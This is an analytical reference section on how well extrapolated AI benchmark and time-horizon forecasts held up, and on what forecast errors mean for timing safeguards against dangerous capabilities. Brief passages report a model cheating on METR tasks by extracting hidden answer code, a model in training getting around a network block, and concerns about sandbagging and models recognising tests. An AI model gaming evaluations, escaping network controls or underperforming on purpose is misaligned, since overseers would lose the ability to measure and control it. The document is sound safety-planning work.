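where g is the growth factor per year. The earlier estimate from Sarma and colleagues was four- to sixfold a year, so a factor of five is a reasonable middle value. If better training methods also made each operation three times as productive every year, effective compute would grow 15-fold. The threefold gain is an assumption, though it is in the same range as the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues measured between models of 2022–23 and 2024–25. Pimpale and colleagues cite an older study, from 2022, in which the compute of large training runs doubled every nine months,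 or grew about 2.5-fold a year.

| Growth per year | 1.5 orders of magnitude | 2 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (older estimate) | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 5-fold (compute alone) | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 15-fold (compute and methods) | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The limit of two orders of magnitude comes from models that shared one design and one collection of training text, so it doesn't show that benchmark forecasts work for two or three years. Costa contrasts such controlled families, which isolate the effect of training, with the public record of frontier models, which mixes developers, methods and test setups. In Mertens and colleagues' data, models from a single developer could differ 41-fold in efficiency, which is 1.6 of the two orders of magnitude the forecast is supposed to cover.

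Another problem with the 1.7-year figure is that it counts better methods only as extra compute. The scaling test worked because the methods stayed the same, so the faster methods improve, the less useful the test is for predicting the next model.

Forecasting a score for a given date also requires forecasting compute. If a forecaster assumes that compute grows fivefold a year for 2.9 years and the true rate is fourfold or sixfold, compute will differ from the forecast by about a quarter of an order of magnitude. At Mertens and colleagues' average slope, that shifts a score near 50% by about 5 points, not counting any error in the curve itself.

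### How far ahead a forecast is usable

No study has established a general lead time beyond which extrapolations become unreliable. Errors grew gradually in both Farmer and Lafond's data and Thomas and colleagues' data, so any limit depends on how much error the user can accept. The guidance below uses a typical error of about 10 percentage points as the limit. This guidance is a judgement based on a small number of tests, mostly on benchmarks that models later mastered.

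When the best score is below about 10%, the evidence does not support a single-number forecast even six months ahead. The sigmoid forecast for ARC-AGI-2 was 35 points too high six months ahead, and the forecasters in the MATH contest were 38 points too low after ten months. Ho and colleagues note that David Owen had the same difficulty in his 2024 study before scores reached the steep part of the curve. A forecaster can still give a wide range, such as the 12% to 53% in the invented example, and narrow it when scores begin to rise.

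For scores between roughly 20% and 80%, three to six months is a reasonable lead time for a sigmoid or two-step forecast. The ARC-AGI-2 forecasts from a score of 37.6% missed by 8 points at three months and 2 points at six. Pimpale and colleagues' date-based two-step forecasts had typical errors of 8 to 10 points, though repeating the last score did about as well on their data. The evidence extends to about a year. At that lead time, the 421 survey respondents missed by 10 points on average, but by 20 on one benchmark. Beyond a year, a forecast depends mainly on the assumption that the pace of progress will hold.

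Above about 80%, errors stay small in percentage points for longer, but they can be a large share of the points left to gain. On ARC-AGI-2, starting from a score of 77.1%, which left only 23 points to gain, the sigmoid forecast was 6 points too high at three months and 7 at six. Such forecasts are accurate enough to predict that a benchmark will soon stop separating the best models. They are a poor basis for predicting when models will reach 95% or 99%, because a few faulty or unusually hard questions can delay that date indefinitely.

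There is fairly good evidence that a developer that keeps its training methods fixed can extrapolate its average score over many tasks across a tenfold increase in compute. The limit is about a hundredfold, and forecasts for single tasks can fail well before that.

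## Cyber and autonomy forecasts checked against later models

Several forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 cover skills similar to those in safety policies, such as hacking, writing software and doing machine-learning research. Pimpale and colleagues published the best-documented ones in February 2025, using a method that had done well in their backtest on question-answering tests.

### Three benchmark forecasts for January 2026

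Pimpale and colleagues predicted the best scores of AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench's hacking exercises, and RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert. The forecasts depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. The low-elicitation forecasts assume a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages per task. The high-elicitation forecasts also use scores from public leaderboards, where teams tune their scaffolds to the benchmark. No public high-elicitation scores existed for RE-Bench.

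The results in the table are the best scores at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI used to grade its survey of 421 people. "No change" repeats the best score from the start of that year. The misses are for the high-elicitation forecast, except on RE-Bench, where they are for the low-elicitation forecast. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Benchmark | Low | High | Result | Miss | "No change" |
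|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | +6 | −9 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | −16 | −47 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 | −0.40 | −0.62 |

The method beat a forecast of no change on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. On the first two, it also came close to the survey's median answers of 88% and 62%. On RE-Bench, the survey's median of 1.1 was far more accurate than the fitted curve.

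Limited elicitation may explain part of the RE-Bench miss. METR had made little effort to tune the agents whose scores went into the fit, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too low. Differences in elicitation also make the low-elicitation forecasts for the other two benchmarks hard to score. The best Cybench result was 27 points above the low-elicitation forecast, but only a run with the same simple scaffold could show how much of that gap came from better models.

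The number of attempts also affects the score. Suppose an agent always solves 60% of the tasks, solves another 20% half the time, and never solves the rest. It scores 70% on average with one attempt per task, 75% if the better of two attempts counts, and 79% with the best of five. Leaving out tasks can also raise the score. An agent that solves 30 of 40 tasks scores 75%, but if its developer drops three of the unsolved tasks because they do not run properly, the score rises to 81%.

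Cybench is more sensitive to such choices than SWE-bench Verified because it has far fewer tasks. Pimpale and colleagues' own Cybench scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with one attempt at each of 40 tasks. The 16-point miss therefore amounts to six or seven tasks. Some of their SWE-bench scores seem to come from 498 or 499 of the 500 problems, which makes almost no difference.

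Relying on Elo ratings also weakens the method when it forecasts agent benchmarks. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same rating (1285 and 1284), but with the simple scaffold GPT-4o fixed 21% of the SWE-bench bugs and Claude fixed 33%. OpenAI's o1-mini had a higher rating than either but fixed only 18%. If developers concentrate on training agents, agent scores can rise faster than Elo, and a forecast based on Elo will then be too low.

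Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach a high score on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Score | Central date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (high elicitation) | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (high elicitation) | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Agents reached a score of 1 on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, about a year before the forecast's central date. That falls within the forecast range unless they reached it before August 2025, but the range spans almost eight years, which is too wide to be of much use for planning.

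The best score on SWE-bench Verified was still 80.9% in February 2026, so the forecast was right that no model would reach 90% before October 2025. Later scores are harder to use for checking the forecast because OpenAI's audit found serious defects in about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that scores 90% must have passed at least 32 of those, perhaps partly by reproducing published fixes from its training data.

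The Cybench forecasts of 66% in January and 90% in December imply a gain of about 0.14 logits a month. At that pace, the actual score of 82% would have risen to 90% around the end of May 2026 (calculated for this reference), half a year before the forecast's central date but still within its range.

### METR's seven-month trend

The table extends the seven-month doubling that METR reported in March 2025. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and has a time horizon of 60 minutes. It uses a doubling time of 196 days, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for the whole period since 2019. The forecasts were calculated for this reference.

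| Model | Release | Trend | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 2.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 3.4 hours | 12.0 hours |

METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result as on-trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, had twice the time horizon. Some of that difference comes from METR's change of test suite, because the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max figure is from the old suite, on which Opus 4.5 got 4.8 hours. The change affected GPT-5 even more, raising its time horizon from 2.3 hours to 3.6.

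By February 2026 the trend was too low by a factor of 3.5. It would not have reached 12 hours until late January 2027, almost a year after Opus 4.6 did.

According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but this estimate relied on only six data points. Extending the faster trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 5 to 14 hours for February 2026, a range that includes the measured value. Forecasters in early 2025 therefore had to choose between the slower long-term trend and a faster recent one based on much less data.

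### How reliable the figure of 12 hours is

METR models the chance that an AI system completes a task as

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in this fit. An extra term in the calculation pulled β towards zero and made every curve too flat, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. The other figures in the table above are older, so some may be slightly too high.

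Even with the corrected curve, better results can lower a model's time horizon. When the researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it could drop more steeply. The same change almost doubled the time horizon at an 80% success rate, to over two hours.

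How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The times for the tasks that look longest are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, the researcher added artificial noise to the task lengths, observed how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon under several analyses.

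| Analysis | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

All of these are longer than the 3.4 hours that the seven-month trend predicted. The corrections would also change the trend's starting point, but they had little effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models. Ajeya Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, in Planned Obsolescence, gives METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend's prediction was therefore too low, by a factor that could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 20.

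The drop from 12.0 to 7.2 hours on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and the researcher found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The researcher concludes that a small number of tasks can strongly affect a model's time horizon.

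The small number of tasks was a problem for earlier models too. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most for the 2025 results. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its score by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of its main authors also warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

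### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

METR's exponential and the competing sigmoid of Ge and colleagues can now be checked against newer models. Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. It would therefore be unfair to grade their sigmoid as a firm prediction, but later results can still test what it implies.

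Their single sigmoid was steepest on 6 June 2025, the point where a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling. On the test suite they used, METR measured 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The midpoint would therefore be about 103 minutes and the ceiling about 3.4 hours (a rough calculation for this reference, not a figure from their paper).

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level, scoring 4.8 hours on the same suite. METR added this result to its public tracker on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the newest model in the paper's data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Opus 4.5 result alone did not refute the curve, because its 95% range started at 1.8 hours. The Opus 4.6 result was stronger evidence against the curve, because the low end of its range was above 5 hours.

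Ge and colleagues' other model multiplies two sigmoids. The one for the underlying language model was steepest in November 2024, and the one for reasoning was projected to be steepest in June 2026. The combined projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when the seven-month trend gives a time horizon of about six hours. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours five months earlier, before the two projections diverged, so this model was too low for the same reason as the exponential.

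This does not rule out a later plateau. According to Ge and colleagues, exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs take over when old ones level off, and they leave it to others to judge how likely that is. METR objects to such fits on different grounds, arguing in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that early data barely constrain the ceiling.

### When models outgrew the test suite

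After February 2026, the test suite became a bigger problem than the choice of curve. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, exposed a different problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. R&D World reports the time horizons that METR got from three ways of treating the cheating:

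| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. For the 71-hour estimate, the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The choice of rule decides which forecast looks right. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, a doubling time of 196 days gives 11.4 hours for late June 2026, almost exactly what METR's usual rule produced. A doubling time of 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, gives 28 hours, which is too high under that rule and too low under the other two. (Both forecasts are calculations for this reference.)

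On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly under 20 hours, and raised the figure in case progress had sped up. A month later, she called the forecast much too conservative after Opus 4.6 solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

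METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The article also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

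Assuming a 40-hour working week, this result is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well short of her February guess. It also tests the doubling times METR published in January. The table, calculated for this reference, extends each of them from Opus 4.5 to early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
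|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours |

The shortest period gave the best forecast, but this is weak evidence for short periods because there is only one such comparison, the working-week figure is second-hand and approximate, and METR had added longer tasks to its suite in the meantime. METR's later correction would lower all three forecasts by up to a fifth, bringing the last one to about 39 hours.

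### Cyber estimates from the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures time horizons for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a system, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives two earlier estimates of the doubling time. AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and, internally, 4.7 months by February 2026, counted from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far better than either trend implied.

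AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes. If that was typical of the frontier, doubling every 8 months would give a horizon of about half an hour in mid-May 2026, and doubling every 4.7 months would give about 50 minutes (calculated for this reference). Both figures are far below what later models achieved. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview did so on all six.

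These results do not establish a reliable new trend. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the suite cannot show where the two models would start to fail. AISI said it was unclear whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and described its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The February estimate was internal, so it is a less convincing test than a forecast published in advance.

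The earlier estimates did not depend on any one model. The February doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. This check could not have revealed the coming jump, because every model in the data followed the old trend.

Testing conditions also affect the level of the results. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In its simulated attacks on small company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve beyond that. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both simulations, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A forecast that counts only new model releases would miss improvements of this kind.

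A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research found slower growth that also sped up over time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a cyber time horizon of about three hours. That is a quarter of Opus 4.6's time horizon on METR's tasks, so a forecast of software skills cannot simply substitute for a forecast of cyber skills.

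### Forecasts of real work

A forecast can be too low for a benchmark and still too high for the work that the benchmark is supposed to represent. OpenAI has published success rates for its own coding agents on research tasks inside the company. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents' results changed as follows:

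| Time a person would need | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent with a time horizon of a working week should complete well over half of such tasks. Results by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also warned that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the two columns are not a controlled comparison.

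In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI and Google data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He says the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied.

A rough check made for this reference applies METR's formula to the published percentages. It places each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and assumes that the later figures are from October. The 50% time horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This supports Naam's point about reliable performance, but the 80% figures require extending the curve to much shorter tasks than those in the data.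 The 50% time horizon for real work is far shorter than in METR's results, but its growth rate lags much less.

Benchmarks may also select for tasks that AI does well. METR's tasks, for example, have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Even with an accurate forecast of METR's time horizon, predicting performance on messier work therefore requires a separate estimate of how far success on the benchmark carries over.

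### Why most of the misses were too low

Most of the benchmark forecasts above were too low, but forecasters who expected acceleration sometimes predicted too much progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. That month, a reader noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the best score was 75%. According to another reader, the scenario's graph showed an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR's figure was still 1.5 hours the following spring, before the result for Mythos Preview.

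The forecasts based on METR's trend, the long-run cyber trends, and the line from release dates to Elo were all too low. Each assumed a constant rate of progress, which forecasters had estimated largely from models built before the shift to reasoning models. This method gives forecasts that are too low when progress speeds up and too high when it slows down. Most of these tests cover the same period of acceleration, so together they are closer to one observation than to five or six.

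The method still matters because a trend fitted to a short record adjusts sooner when the pace of progress changes. That helped in forecasting GPT-6 Astra, but if progress had slowed in 2026, the shortest record would have produced the worst of the three forecasts.

Sources disagree on whether the acceleration is continuing. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research, and its team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The estimate draws partly on internal models that outsiders cannot test. OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen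 by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

These forecasts all cover work done on a computer, mostly in fields where a program can check the answer. They do not test forecasts for biology, such as future scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research. Raising a biology forecast because the cyber forecasts were too low would mean assuming the same acceleration in biology.

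## What the errors mean for dangerous-capability thresholds

Developers who must build safeguards before models reach a dangerous-capability threshold have to plan around the date they expect that to happen. An error in the forecast score matters to them because it makes that date too early or too late.

### From score errors to date errors

If the frontier gains logits at a steady pace, the conversion is a simple division:

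error in months ≈ error in logits / logits gained per month

A one-logit error equals 4 months on a benchmark that gains 0.25 logits a month, and 20 months on one that gains 0.05. The error in months is the error in logits divided by the monthly gain of the lower curve, which is the actual scores if the forecast was too high and the forecast if it was too low.

The table, calculated for this reference, applies the conversion to the sigmoid's three six-month forecasts for ARC-AGI-2, all of which were too high.

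| Cutoff | Forecast | Result | Miss in points | Miss in logits | Logits gained per month | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 72.5% | 37.6% | 35 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 months |
| Nov. 2025 | 86.8% | 85.0% | 2 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 1 month |
| Feb. 2026 | 97.1% | 90.4% | 7 | 1.3 | 0.17 | 7.5 months |

The forecast that missed by 35 points got the date wrong by only two and a half months because scores were rising fast. The forecast that missed by 7 points will be off by three times as long if the last observed pace continues, so a planner who judged the two by percentage points would have trusted the one with the larger date error.

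For time horizons, the error in months is the number of doublings the forecast was off by, multiplied by the doubling time. For example, the long-run trend missed Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by a factor of 3.5, which is 1.8 doublings, or almost a year.

The date also depends on the threshold, and developers do not define their thresholds as benchmark scores. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

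A forecaster therefore has to guess which score corresponds to the dangerous capability. If that guess and the score forecast are each typically off by one logit, and the two errors are independent, the combined error is about 1.4 logits. That is equivalent to nearly 6 months of progress at the faster pace and 28 months at the slower one.

### Preparation time and review intervals

There is little public evidence on how long safeguards take to build. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives one example. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty combined. Anthropic warned that progress might be hard to predict and gave itself until January 2027. It finished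 in October 2026, after seven and a half months.

Repairs can be faster. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a model in training got around a network block. But the length of such a stop is weak evidence of how long it takes to develop a new kind of safeguard.

Suppose a developer starts building safeguards when the best model scores 20% on a relevant test, and the work takes seven and a half months. By the time the safeguards are ready, the best model will score 27% if scores rise by 0.05 logits a month, and 62% if they rise by 0.25. Faster progress makes errors in forecast dates shorter, but the developer also has to start work while scores are still low, when forecasts are least reliable.

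The gaps between reviews raise the same problem. Anthropic promises a Risk Report, an assessment of its models' dangers and safeguards, every three to six months. Each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the latest information could be seven months old when the next report appears. A score rising by 0.25 logits a month would go from 20% to 59% in that time.

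Two further rules shorten the gap. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the 30 days run from the determination, not from the end of training. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the company's internal models finished training between July and October 2026, a faster pace than that of the regular reports.

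More frequent testing can lower the quality of each round. Anthropic used to test every three months, but in 2024 it completed a round three days late and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Tying reviews to these steps suits a frontier that advances in jumps, but a review of a finished model cannot give months of warning.

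Anthropic's first policy included some forecasting through a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to give warning before a larger model crossed a threshold. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not support confident predictions of this kind. It relied on rough estimates instead, and wrote that quantitative predictions might become necessary. If the margin is in training compute, it corresponds to about 0.6 logits at Mertens and colleagues' average slope, enough to raise a score from 20% to 32%. If scores rise by 0.25 logits a month, the margin gives about two and a half months of warning (calculated for this reference).

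A developer that gets too little warning can still hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that paused work has to wait until the safeguards are ready.

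If a developer notices a dangerous capability in time, it can pause, so the forecasting error causes only a delay. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for "Critical" systems during development as well, so pausing releases is not enough for the most dangerous models. A pause also doesn't stop competitors, and Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the world could end up less safe.

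### Whether past errors carry over to dangerous capabilities

An analyst who takes the errors from benchmark backtests and applies them to a dangerous capability is assuming four things:

1. Tests of dangerous capabilities resemble the benchmarks in the backtests.
2. The same forces drive the scores on both.
3. Future errors will be about as large as past ones.
4. The score tracks danger in the real world.

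Tests of dangerous capabilities consist of scored tasks, as ordinary benchmarks do, but they are often much smaller. The AI Security Institute's cyber suite had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so one extra success changes the score on those tasks by 17 points. There are also results for only a few models. Costa found no METR time horizons for the open-weight models in his sample, although anyone can download such models and remove their safeguards. Extrapolation errors should therefore be larger than on an ordinary benchmark with hundreds of questions.

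The assumption that the same forces are at work is most plausible for cyber attacks, which draw on programming skills that developers deliberately train. It is more doubtful for biology, where computers often cannot check the answers. Refusals also weaken the assumption, because they can lower a model's score even when its ability has risen. Suppose one model can do 80% of the tasks in a test but refuses 30% of them at random, and its successor can do 90% but refuses half. The measured score falls from 56% to 45%. A developer can avoid this problem by testing a version that does not refuse, but a forecaster who sees only public models cannot.

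Some evidence already suggests that past errors may be a poor guide to future ones. The Indian Express reports that METR found benchmark scores at Anthropic rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a score that the old trend put 12 months away would arrive in about 6 months, or in 4 to 8 months across the interval (calculated for this reference). The estimate covers only one company, but most of the backtests contain at most one such change of pace, so their average errors may understate the errors in a period with several.

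Changes in elicitation can add errors unrelated to new models. Anthropic found that some of its evaluations before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Omitting these techniques throughout a series may leave the trend intact, but introducing them halfway through produces a jump. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-range, precise questions may do badly on long-range, vague ones, and "when will this become dangerous?" is closer to a long-range, vague question.

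A high benchmark score can overstate how dangerous a model is. The score may exaggerate the model's ability if the answers have leaked. For instance, Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on MMLU 57% of the time. Even a real ability may do little harm if attackers face other obstacles, such as well-defended targets.

A score can also be too low because a model recognises that it is being tested and performs worse. OpenAI has made "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, one of its research areas. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says, among other limitations of its safety case, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Backtests cannot measure an error from sandbagging because they use the recorded score as the true value.

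Some of the four assumptions hold better than others. Past errors are a reasonable minimum for future errors on cyber tests that have many tasks and are scored on models that do not refuse, but they are of little use for estimating errors on a small biology test run on public models. The assumption that scores reflect real danger is the weakest of the four in every field. Strengthening it would require evidence from outside the benchmarks, such as trials with realistic targets or records of actual misuse.

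### The case for extrapolating anyway

Poor transfer justifies wider ranges but not necessarily abandoning extrapolation, because the alternatives have problems too. OpenAI waited for test results and had one night between its conclusion about Astra and the announcement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual experts did no better than a simple extension of the trend. Extrapolation also has a long record in a neighbouring field, where Farmer and Lafond could predict roughly how its errors would grow for 53 technologies. Erdil criticises the method for tasks that AI can barely do, but endorses simple extrapolation in many other fields.

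Erdil objects that forecasters who start from present abilities overlook new ones. He reproduces Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do. It does not mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later. Erdil also cites a 2013 study of automation by Frey and Osborne, who expected computers to do well where a programmer could spell out the procedure in advance. But deep learning then produced systems that do many tasks without anyone understanding how they work internally.

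Most of these examples concern which abilities people thought of, not how well a curve through measured scores predicted later ones. They point to the problem that nobody can extrapolate a score for a danger that has no test yet, but they do not show that a forecast for Cybench will fail. Erdil's advice also applies mainly to forecasts more than a few years ahead, while the usable lead time for a single benchmark is closer to six months.

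The two positions therefore mostly concern different cases. Extrapolation is the best guide available when models already complete a fair share of the tasks. When they complete almost none, or no test exists, a fitted curve is falsely reassuring, and a developer has to rely on expert judgement about what future models might do and on regular searches for new abilities.

### Which end of the range to act on

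A late warning can leave a dangerous model without safeguards, while an early one wastes money and effort. If each month of delay costs L and each month of unnecessary preparation costs E, the total expected cost is lowest when safeguards are ready on the date for which

chance that the capability arrives earlier = E/(E + L)

This is the reasoning behind pinball loss, applied to dates. If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, the developer should aim for the median date. If it is nine times as bad, the developer should aim for the date that leaves only a 10% chance of being late.

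Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for a 90% score on Cybench is a useful example, although no developer uses that score as a threshold. In February 2025 they gave a central date of December 2026, with a 95% range starting in April 2026. The table, calculated for this reference, assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve in the early half of the range, and that safeguards take seven and a half months to build.

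| Chance of being late | Safeguards ready | Work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | December 2026 | May 2026 |
| 10% | End of June 2026 | Mid-November 2025 |
| 10%, with the range 1.4 times as wide | Early May 2026 | Late September 2025 |

The last row uses the factor by which typical errors in Farmer and Lafond's data exceeded those predicted by their formula. Widening the range barely changes the plan of a developer who aims for the central date, but it moves the work almost two months earlier for one who aims for the early end. The drawback of aiming early is that, if the central forecast is right, the safeguards will be ready about half a year before they are needed.

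Sarma and colleagues review the arguments for and against acting early. The case for it is that missing safeguards could lead to severe harm, whereas investment in testing and expertise keeps its value even if made too soon. The case against it is that premature rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source development and may cripple defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to underrate because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. The argument that acting late is worse than acting early could also justify almost any precaution if taken to extremes. Sarma and colleagues still conclude that, for security and safety, policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

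The formula shows that this dispute is about the ratio of L to E, but does not settle the dispute. That ratio differs from one measure to another. Tests and monitoring cost little to build and remain useful, so a developer can start building them at the early end of the range. Withholding a finished model is expensive and easy to reverse, so it makes more sense to wait for signs of the capability itself before doing so.

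OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that a developer can act on such signs before they are conclusive. Help Net Security reports that the company isolated the model's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's assessment was still preliminary then, and it had not classified the model as "Critical".

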